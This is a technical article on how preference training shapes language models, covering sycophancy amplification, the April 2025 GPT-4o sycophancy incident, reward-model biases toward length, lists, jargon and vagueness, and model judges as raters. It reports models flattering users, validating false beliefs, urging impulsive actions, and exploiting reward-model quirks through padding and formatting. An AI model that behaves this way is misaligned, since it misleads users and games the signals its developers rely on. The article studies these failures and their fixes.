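Log-odds give heavy losses a lot of weight. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other tenth are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of the comparisons, but its average lead in log-odds is −0.09. Very weak optimization would therefore make the model slightly less sycophantic, mainly by removing the absurd responses.

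Stronger optimization removes them almost completely and then favours the remaining plausible agreeing responses. At a strength of 5, agreement in this example rises from 20% to 63%. A developer who checked the model early in training could therefore see sycophancy fall before it rose.

Rare, excellent corrections have the opposite effect. In the example where agreement leads by 0.405, if one correction in twenty is explained so well that it beats an agreeing response 75% of the time, agreement still wins 58% of comparisons and has the higher average score. Yet optimizing at a strength of 5 favors the excellent corrections so heavily that agreement falls from 20% to 2% of responses. The outcome of strong optimization depends on the best responses of each kind, so the quality of the best corrections may matter more than how often raters prefer an average correction.

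The average log-odds can also be misleading when no set of scores fits the raters' choices, which can happen when one reward model is trained on the choices of groups with different tastes. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the labels favour agreement by an average of 0.32, but the fitted reward model favours correction by 0.07.

### Tests on real models

Shapira and colleagues looked for this tilt in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. Their prompts were mostly factual questions with some pressure from the user, such as a wrong guess or the reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to be accurate. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

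They then had another language model answer the same prompts without those instructions, and used a reward model to select the best of N responses. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This is almost guaranteed once a reward model ranks agreeing candidates higher, because a larger N gives it more of them to choose from. The experiment's main contribution is to show that a tilt measured on instructed responses carries over to responses that a different model writes without such instructions.

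The 30–40% figure is less certain. A model told to support the user may also write more warmly or assertively, and reward models may score that style higher regardless of agreement. The researchers acknowledge this and didn't control for length or sentiment. One of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which involves no false belief. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer. If the published rate counts those prompts, part of it reflects agreement that a good reward model should score higher.

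The theorem assumes that training reaches the ideal optimum, and linking its result to the raters also requires assuming unlimited labels. Real training meets neither assumption, and errors in an over-optimized reward model could change the outcome.

Results from Anthropic's training were mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among up to 32 responses, the selected responses deferred less to users' wrong answers and repeated fewer of their mistakes. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, repeated mistakes became more common, and so did feedback tailored to what the user hoped to hear. This is consistent with the theorem, because its prediction depends on the starting model's responses and the prompts it gets.

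Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model with rewards from a model judge. The judge's grading instructions either emphasized a value, such as supportiveness or social harmony, or favoured its opposite. After 10 training steps, models trained with the emphasized values wrongly agreed with users 0.3 percentage points more often than models trained with the opposite values. The gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, when the experiment ended.

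The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Some of the resulting instructions were almost explicit requests for it. The one for social harmony, for example, rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that optimization can enlarge a tilt over time, but not how large the tilt is in ordinary training.

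### How much comes from earlier training

Preference labels may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training. Their benchmarks measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, shared the user's opinions, and validated users who asked for personal advice.

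Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In Tülu 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, but giving in to pressure fell from 50.9% to 45.1%. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for opinions in OLMo 3, came in a reinforcement learning stage after preference training.

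These results fit the theorem better than the paper's title might suggest. Optimization should reduce sycophancy wherever corrections score higher than agreement, and it has little room to increase sycophancy that is already near its maximum. SmolLM3 agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training. Yang and colleagues also found a tilt in the preference data. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy, and in all three families the chosen responses activated it more strongly than the rejected ones.

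Preference labels may also influence earlier training, because larger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the text used for supervised fine-tuning. The study can't trace that influence, and its three small models may not represent the largest ones. Even so, its results make it unsafe to assume that a model's sycophancy came from its raters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

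The best-known case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

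OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included more recent data and changes to memory, which lets the model use information from a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

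A made-up example shows how shifting the weights could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.3 above agreement, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.6 above corrections. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, corrections lead by 0.12 overall. If the primary signal's weight drops to 60%, agreement leads by 0.06. Optimization then pushes the model toward agreement, even though no user or rater has changed their mind.

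OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy, a risk the company had discussed. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

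The A/B tests were a poor check on the thumbs signal because both relied on users' immediate reactions. If users reward agreement with a thumbs-up, they will probably also favour an agreeable model in an A/B test. OpenAI had warned against this kind of overlap in its 2019 summarization project.

OpenAI's explanation of the causes is tentative. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the week after the release, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the fuller account, dated 2 May, it gave an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial alone. It said that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

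Neither account includes figures or describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The incident therefore shows that a reward mixture that passed OpenAI's checks produced a markedly sycophantic model, but not that thumbs-up clicks alone would have done so.

The incident also bears on a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. A rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the response that confirms it, and users who rate answers to their own prompts always share it. ChatGPT's thumbs data and Chatbot Arena's votes both come from such users. Chatbot Arena's large margin for agreement on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but the three datasets in that comparison also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions. A proper test would have prompt writers and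 independent raters label the same pairs, but nobody seems to have run one.

### Correcting the reward for agreement

If a developer can detect sycophantic responses, the simplest correction is to subtract a penalty from their scores. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents optimization from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start:

penalty = β × log[M(agree) / M(correct)], or zero if this is negative

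In the example with the 60% majority, the penalty is 0.405, equal to the lead that raters gave to agreement. The trained model then agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, as the starting model did. The penalty doesn't change how the reward ranks agreeing responses against each other, or corrections against each other. It also doesn't reduce the sycophancy that the starting model already had, which could be most of the total if Yang and colleagues are right.

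The right penalty differs between prompts, and calculating it for each one would take a lot of computation. A single penalty for all prompts can keep the average rate of sycophancy from rising, though the rate may still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their own version of the penalty.

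Any such penalty requires detecting whether the response agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. Mistakes about whether the user is wrong would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Optimization will also favor sycophantic responses that the detector misses, such as one that never endorses the false belief but leaves out every fact against it.

Penalties for sycophancy can also go too far. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but also reports on "wet blanket" responses, which seem to be the opposite fault.

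Sharma and colleagues tried an easier correction. Before the Claude 2 reward model scored a conversation, they added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. Responses selected with this modified model were consistently less sycophantic than those selected with the original. The reward model had evidently learned something about truthfulness from the labels that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

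In a harder test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each misconception. On the most difficult misconceptions, the original Claude 2 reward model still selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have done so about 25% of the time, because the model had written no truthful response to about a quarter of these misconceptions.

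Developers could also change the labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking separately how often the labels favour agreement with valid and invalid claims, then giving more weight to examples where the user needed correcting. This would make it harder for a reward model to learn that agreement is good in general. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI mostly announced changes to its release process, including tests for sycophancy and a commitment to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

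### Sycophancy in 2026 models

By 2026, leading models differed widely in how much they deferred to users. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (*Pander Score*, 2026) tested 18 models on 349 factual claims. For each claim, they generated 32 prompts written as if by users who seemed to believe it, doubt it or have no view, and screened out prompts that introduced new evidence. Model judges estimated how strongly each prompt and each answer supported the claim.

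The score is 100 times the slope of the answer's support for a claim against the user's support for it, both measured in log-odds. A score of 0 means the user's apparent belief makes no difference to the answer. With a score of 28, if the user's confidence in a claim rises from 20% to 80%, the confidence expressed in the answer might rise from 40% to 60%.

| Model (August 2026) | Questions in conversation | Instructions to do a task |
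|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models deferred more when the user gave them a task. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor says a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. A model that would dispute this claim in conversation may simply write it into the report. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the claim's truth clearly mattered, so writing one-sided debating points on request wouldn't raise a model's score.

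The ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. Changing the model judges reordered only models that were statistically tied. But one of the two main judges, used alone, scored every model 6 to 34 points higher for instructions than the other did.

Information about the user can make a model more sycophantic even after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can contribute to sycophancy, although a short profile directly before a message is a stronger cue than most remembered details. When a long conversation separated the profile from the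 message, the increase over the message alone fell to between 2.4 and 3.5 points.

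## Length, lists, jargon and vagueness: how reward models exaggerate patterns in labels

The amplification theorem describes how optimization affects a bias already in a reward model's scores, but not how the bias got there. A reward model might reproduce a slight pattern in its labels accurately, exaggerate it, or favour something the labels never rewarded. Length and formatting are good features for studying this because software can measure them and a rewrite can change them while leaving the facts mostly unchanged.

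### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's opinion. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

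Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human choice. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs, and three model judges compared them. The study uses two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which a model favours the response with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

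The ideal skew isn't necessarily 50%, because a list may really be the better answer. It is whatever share the human majority chose.

| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human majority's skew | Miscalibration | Pairs with unanimous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% | 42% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% | 16% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 32% |
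| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% | 57% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below the majority's | about 50% | 40.6% | 22% |

The limit given for length follows from the average miscalibration of 39.4%. The last column is calculated from the paper's agreement rates, which leave out pairs without a clear winner.

The reward models did well on structure mostly because people usually preferred lists. Always picking the list would have disagreed with the majority on about 10% of pairs. The reward models were close to neutral on jargon, but people usually rejected it. Choosing jargon at random 47.5% of the time would have disagreed with the majority on about 48% of pairs, so the reward models did no better than chance. The model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, and they also chose the sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time.

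### How far to trust the human side

On length and sycophancy, the raters were unanimous no more often than if all three had chosen at random. Three different raters would often have produced a different majority, so even a perfect reward model would have had high miscalibration on these features. The skew figures are more reliable because they average over about 100 pairs. The human figure for length has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, much smaller than the gap between 33.7% and 60.1%.

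Agreement was highest on vagueness, but the three raters were co-authors of the paper and knew what the pairs were meant to test. The vague responses may also have differed in other ways. In the paper's example, the vague response is a series of short headed items and the specific one is ordinary prose, so a preference for lists could explain some of the apparent preference for vagueness.

The length pairs are also unusual. GPT-4o was told to make a response longer and change nothing else, which is likely to produce padding, whereas longer responses in ordinary use tend to say more. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that in votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred response averaged 192 words and the rejected one 160. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) cautions that people may prefer more detail, so a good reward model's scores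 might still correlate with length. The experiment shows that reward models are poor at telling padding from detail, but it doesn't show that people prefer short answers.

### How a weak pattern becomes a strong rule

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection of preference pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of those pairs to see whether the labels favoured the same features. When only one response was structured, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

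They also measured how strongly each feature correlated with choices on the rewritten pairs. The average across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. They conclude that preference training can magnify subtle patterns in its data.

Some of this magnification would occur even if the reward model made no mistakes. In a Bradley-Terry model, a 54.4% win rate corresponds to a score lead of 0.18. Suppose a reward model learns exactly this lead for jargon. In an ordinary pair, other differences usually outweigh it. For example, a correct answer might score about 2 points higher than a wrong one, regardless of which contains the jargon. But if two responses differ only in jargon, the one with jargon always scores higher. The reward model still accurately predicts that only 54% of raters would choose it, but its skew is 100% because skew, like best-of-N selection, depends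 only on which response scores higher.

Reward models can also learn easy features too well. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. The model was most confident on pairs where the longer response had the winning label, and it did poorly on pairs where the shorter one did. Length bias persisted even after the researchers balanced the data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that reducing quality to a single score favours features that are simple to represent. Length is much simpler to represent than, say, whether each sentence adds something.

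The correlations of −0.12 and +0.36 are weaker evidence of exaggeration than they seem, because they compare reward models with new raters, who hadn't supplied the training labels. The training labels slightly favoured jargon, while the new raters strongly disfavoured it. The reward models' 47.5% lies between the two, which looks more like a difference between two sources of labels than like exaggeration. For length, the correlation in the training labels was about the same as among the new raters, who usually chose the shorter response, so the reward models' preference for longer responses may have come from elsewhere, such as the language models they were built from.

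### Most of the "human" labels came from a model

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the 65.5% and 54.4% as choices by human annotators. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list where the labels came from, and few came from people comparing responses. The first version had 81,973 pairs:

| Source of the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
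| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People, from HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% |
| WildGuardMix, listed as human | 6,709 | 8% |

For the WildGuardMix pairs, Liu and colleagues labelled the refusal as preferred if the prompt was harmful, and the answer that complied as preferred if the prompt was harmless. They then kept only pairs that an earlier version of their reward model ranked correctly. The version of the dataset that Bharadwaj and colleagues used has about 5,000 fewer pairs, nearly all removed from the part that ArmoRM labelled, so the shares are similar. If the 2,500 pairs were a random sample, people had rated the responses in only about 230 of them.

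The 65.5% therefore mostly describes ArmoRM's scores, and even ArmoRM may not have been rewarding the lists themselves. When Zhang and colleagues gave it 200 pairs that were identical except for one kind of formatting, it chose the version with a list 50.5% of the time and the version with bold text 98% of the time. Lists in the Skywork collection may have won because they came with bold headings or because the better answers happened to contain them, and we can't tell which from a correlation in the labels.

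### Adding a few biased labels

To test whether labels can cause such a preference, Zhang and colleagues took pairs from UltraFeedback, removed every pair that contained lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the response with a list in 51% of otherwise identical pairs. They then added pairs in which a response with a list always won against the same response without one. Adding 0.14%, at most about 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

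The added pairs were unusually effective because the two responses in each pair differed only in whether they used a list, the list always won, and no other pair in the dataset contradicted that preference. Lists sometimes lose in ordinary data, so a similar number of pairs would probably have a smaller effect there. But the experiment shows that very few labels can create a formatting preference.

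Language models trained with the biased reward models, whether through DPO or reinforcement learning, used more bold text and lists. The effect was stronger when the model kept generating new responses for the reward model to score than when it trained on one fixed batch. A model that keeps generating new responses can learn to use a high-scoring format everywhere, which is easier than improving the content.

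### Repair with counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases by adding training pairs that contradict them. They took existing pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and kept the original label. In the new pairs, the padded or jargon-filled response was therefore the rejected one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature and trained the reward models a little further on them.

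Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. The 3-point improvement on length is well within the margin of error. Miscalibration rose by about 4 or 5 points on lists and sycophancy, which is also within the margin of error. A rise makes sense there because the reward models already matched people on lists and favoured sycophancy slightly less than people did, so pushing them further would move them away from people's preferences.

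In every counterexample, the feature appears in a response that was already worse and is rejected. There are no cases where the feature improves a response and that response is preferred. GPT-4o also rewrote only the rejected responses, so a reward model could lower its miscalibration partly by learning to give lower scores to text with signs of GPT-4o's rewriting. Tests on naturally long or technical answers would help rule this out.

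Overcorrection has since been found in leading reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, using correct answers that averaged 171 words, padded versions that averaged 477, and wrong answers of ordinary length. The oldest model was more likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Three of the five models came from the series described in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which reports strong resistance to style biases.

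Fein and colleagues corrected the models without new preference labels. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates padded answers from concise ones, and removed the activity along that direction before the model computed its score. Among 64 responses to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. They didn't train language models with the corrected scores, so the effect on finished models is unknown.

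### Longer answers

Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, so some change in how a model writes is intended, but added length often isn't. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning has consistently made responses longer, and that benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 now adjust their scores for length.

*RRM* (2024) links this to the labels more directly. In its ordinary training data, the chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of pairs. *RRM* also trained a second reward model on an augmented version of the data with more balanced lengths. Language models trained with the ordinary reward model wrote longer responses than those trained with the second one. The augmentation changed more than length, so the length balance may not account for the whole difference.

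Repeated training can make the problem worse. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses a DPO-trained model's own implicit scores to label its new responses for another round of DPO. Without a correction, the winning responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones, which would train the next model to write even longer responses. When a small penalty for each character was subtracted from the scores, the winning responses were on average 21 characters shorter than the losing ones.

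### Overused words

Tuned models also overuse certain words, most famously "delve". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One version had only its initial training, and the other had also been through fine-tuning and DPO. The tuned version used "underscore" 29 times as often and "nuanced" 84 times as often, though the second ratio is unreliable because the untuned version used "nuanced" only about once. Of the 814 words that the tuned version used significantly more, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real abstracts.

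To see whether raters might be responsible for the overuse of certain words, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa so that the group would resemble the workforce that labels data for many companies. The participants compared abstracts of about equal length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. After exclusions, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of these words.

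The paper reports this as highly significant, but its main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20 and each pair received about 135. The paper's other model allows for this, and there the preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance. (The very large value reported for that model tests whether the preference differs from zero.)

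Even if the preference is real, it seems too small to explain the whole increase. A 52.4% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, ideal optimization would multiply the odds of the style with more overused words by 2.6, far less than the 29-fold rise in "underscore". Raters also chose the abstract with more overused words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off. Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), reported a similar reaction to "delve" in an experiment with participants in India.

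The comparison between the two Llama versions also can't separate the effect of DPO from that of earlier fine-tuning. *The One-Word Census* (2026) can, because it tested models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. When prompted about 200 times to pick a word, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 never produced "serendipity" after its initial training. It produced the word 14% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Preference training reduced this habit, and across the models tested, most of the increase in similarity among answers came from supervised fine-tuning. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found widespread stylistic overuse in all 13 models it tested, whether or not they had been tuned to follow instructions.

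Preference training may still matter more in commercial models. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin equivalent of the "not X but Y" construction. Human writers used it 0.9 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times. Ten of 12 openly released training checkpoints, some of which had been through DPO, used it less than 0.5 times. Without similar checkpoints from the commercial models, outsiders can't tell which stage of training produced the habit. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

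## Model judges as raters

Models supplied more than 80% of the labels in the Skywork collection, and they supply much other preference data. A model judge receives a prompt, one or more responses and grading instructions. It may choose the better of two responses, or score each response so that a program can turn the scores into preference labels.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the most widely used datasets of this kind. A pool of 17 models supplied four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 saw all four responses to a prompt together and rated each one from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a separate step it saw each response alone, wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

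Low cost is a large part of the appeal of model judges. For PADMÉ, Chang and colleagues paid six people $50 each to compare 150 pairs of customer-service records, or $2 a pair. Producing 1,000 filtered pairs with models, including the records and the verdicts of two model judges, cost $23.63, or about 2.4 cents a pair. Cui and colleagues add that people's time and knowledge limit human labelling, while model judges should improve as models do. However, none of *UltraFeedback*'s labels come from people, and *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training on them as distillation, in which a model learns from more capable models instead of from human feedback.

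### Four kinds of agreement

A claim that a judge is reliable can refer to any of four comparisons, and each has its own blind spot.

| Comparison | Suitable statistic | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge, repeated runs | Krippendorff's alpha across runs | Errors that the judge repeats |
| Same judge, responses swapped | Share of pairs with the same winner, and which position wins the rest | Biases unrelated to order |
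| Different judges | Alpha, or Cohen's kappa for two judges | Biases that the judges share |
| Judges and people | Agreement with individuals, next to their agreement with each other | Biases that judges share with people |

Consistency across repeated runs is the easiest test for a model judge to pass. Developers often set a judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, to zero so that its output hardly changes between runs. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, had two OpenAI models and two of Meta's Llama models label political statements ten times at this setting. Alpha across the ten runs was close to 1 for the Llama models and 0.78 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least consistent of the four.

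Those values would be excellent for people, but they mean much less for a model, because ten identical labels contain no more information than one. Vallejo Vera and Driggers found that merging the ten runs by majority vote didn't bring the models closer to human raters.

Chang and colleagues ran 25 judges three times each. The judges scored one record at a time from 0 to 1, and the record with the higher score in each pair counted as the preferred one. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each record essentially the same score in every run, but matched the intended answer on only 78.7% of pairs. Llama 3.1 70B's scores varied less between runs than GPT-5.4 nano's (average standard deviation 0.016 against 0.052), but it matched the intended answer less often (70.0% against 79.4%).

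A low standard deviation can also make a judge look reliable when it hardly distinguishes between responses. Qwen3 4B had a standard deviation of only 0.029, but it gave both records the same score in 57% of pairs. The form of alpha for numerical scores avoids this problem because it compares the variation between runs with the variation between items.

Chang and colleagues count ties as wrong answers, which puts Qwen3 4B last, with 36.8% accuracy. When it gave the two records different scores, it was right about 85% of the time. Claude Opus 5, the best judge overall, was right on about 89% of the pairs it didn't tie. The pairs that a weak judge can separate are presumably easier, so the two judges aren't nearly equal in ability. But in preference training a tied pair usually produces no label, which does less harm than a wrong label.

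### Swapping the responses

Judges that compare two responses side by side may favour one position. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested GPT-4 for this bias by showing it pairs of similar answers in both orders. Its verdict stayed the same on 65% of pairs, but it favoured the first answer shown on 30% and the second on 5%. GPT-4 is now an old model and near-equal answers are the hardest case, so these figures are more useful as an example of the test than as an estimate of bias in current judges.

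The effect of position bias on training depends on how the developer orders the responses. If the order is random and position decides 35% of the labels, the effect is the same as flipping 17.5% of all labels at random. If the developer always lists a particular model's response first, position bias skews the labels in that model's favour.

Researchers who calculate agreement between the two presentation orders should record which response won, not which position. A judge that always picks the first response looks perfectly consistent if they record positions, but if they record responses, its two runs never agree and alpha is about −1. Cohen's kappa could still be 0 because it counts fixed habits as part of chance agreement.

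Developers can run every pair in both orders and keep only the labels that don't change. This doubles the number of judgments and discards mostly close pairs. Scoring each response alone avoids order effects but produces more ties. Chang and colleagues had their 25 judges score records alone, and they shuffled the order for the two judges that filtered the dataset. The better-instructed record was second in 511 of the 1,000 final pairs, so the dataset is well balanced by position, but we can't tell from this how many verdicts would have changed if the order had been reversed.

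### Agreement with other judges and with people

Different models agree with each other much less than each agrees with itself. In the political study, alpha between the four models averaged about 0.61, below Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667. Alpha was 0.55 between the two OpenAI models. Agreement with people was lower for most models, ranging from 0.43 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for Llama 3.1.

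Human error limits how often a judge can agree with people. If each person independently errs on 20% of pairs, two people agree 68% of the time, and even a perfect judge agrees with a person only 80% of the time. A judge that errs on 15% of pairs would agree with a person 71% of the time. Judges can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with each other just because they make fewer random mistakes.

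Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other (about 56%). It agreed with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. Cui and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-4 reflects people's collective preferences better. But any reasonably accurate rater should agree more often with a majority than with individuals, because voting removes some of the individuals' mistakes.

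Results for model judges also depend on which people they are compared with. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 language students classified the evaluative language in TED talks, and an experienced linguist classified a sample. The students didn't reach high agreement, and the models came closest to the linguist. With only one expert, we can't tell whether the models were more accurate than the students or had just learned a reading of the theory similar to the linguist's.

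### Consistent labels with a steady bias

Vallejo Vera and Driggers designed the political study to measure bias. They used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos and presented each one five times: once with no party name, and once each as the position of the Greens, the Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party and the far-right Freedom Party. The models had to label each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

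Attributing a statement to the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and attributing it to the Social Democrats made one 6.7 points more likely. Attributing it to the Freedom Party made a "positive" label 15.9 points less likely and a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. The results held when the researchers analysed each model separately, so party names affected even the Llama models, which were almost perfectly consistent.

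In the original experiment, published in 2018, ten people labelled the same statements, and only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party clearly affected their labels. In matching analyses, the Greens' name made a "positive" label 22 points more likely for people and 46 points more likely for models. These figures may overstate the difference between people and models, because the regression measures a party name's effect relative to the random variation in the labels, which is smaller for models.

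Using the party name to label a statement isn't necessarily a mistake, because a call for an objective immigration policy could mean different things coming from the Greens and from the Freedom Party. But anyone who used these labels to compare the parties' wording would find differences that aren't in the wording. A judge that responded just as consistently to headings or a confident tone would easily pass a repeated-run test. A reward model could then learn the bias from relatively few labels, because little random noise would obscure it.

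### Replacing a person with a label

He et al. propose a test of whether a model can replace a human rater. They calculate alpha for a group of people, replace each person in turn with the model, and check whether alpha stays within a set tolerance. Their model passed on a dataset of film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on PolitiFact, which contains fact-checked political statements (p = 0.155). In this kind of test, a small p-value is evidence that the groups are equivalent, while a large one is inconclusive.

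A model that passes is about as consistent with the group as its members are, but it isn't necessarily right. An unusually accurate model could fail, because replacing a careless person with a better rater raises alpha.

Chang and colleagues measured agreement on the 104 human-checked pairs that passed both of PADMÉ's filters. Alpha among the three people on each panel was 0.383. When the researchers replaced one person with the dataset's synthetic label, alpha rose to an average of 0.496 across the three possible replacements. They conclude that the label provides a more consistent consensus than individual raters do.

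The synthetic label records which of the two customer-service agents had the better instructions, not a judge's verdict. But a pair survived filtering only if both model judges agreed with the label, so the label and the judges' verdicts are identical on these 104 pairs. On all 150 pairs, before filtering, the same replacement raised alpha only from 0.350 to 0.372.

The relation alpha = 2p − 1 turns these values into approximate agreement rates. Before filtering, people agreed with each other on 68% of pairs and with the label on 69%. After filtering, the rates were 69% and 78%. Filtering therefore selected pairs on which people agreed with the label, but did little to select pairs on which they agreed with each other.

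If every pair had a right answer and all errors were independent, then

2 × (agreement with the label) − 1 = (1 − 2 × a person's error rate) × (1 − 2 × the label's error rate)

The label would be wrong on about 18% of pairs before filtering and 5% afterwards, while each person would be wrong on about 20%. This favours the filtered labels, but the result depends heavily on raters making independent errors. If people and model judges both mistook a chatty agent for a clear one, they would agree with each other and with a wrong label, and alpha would still rise.

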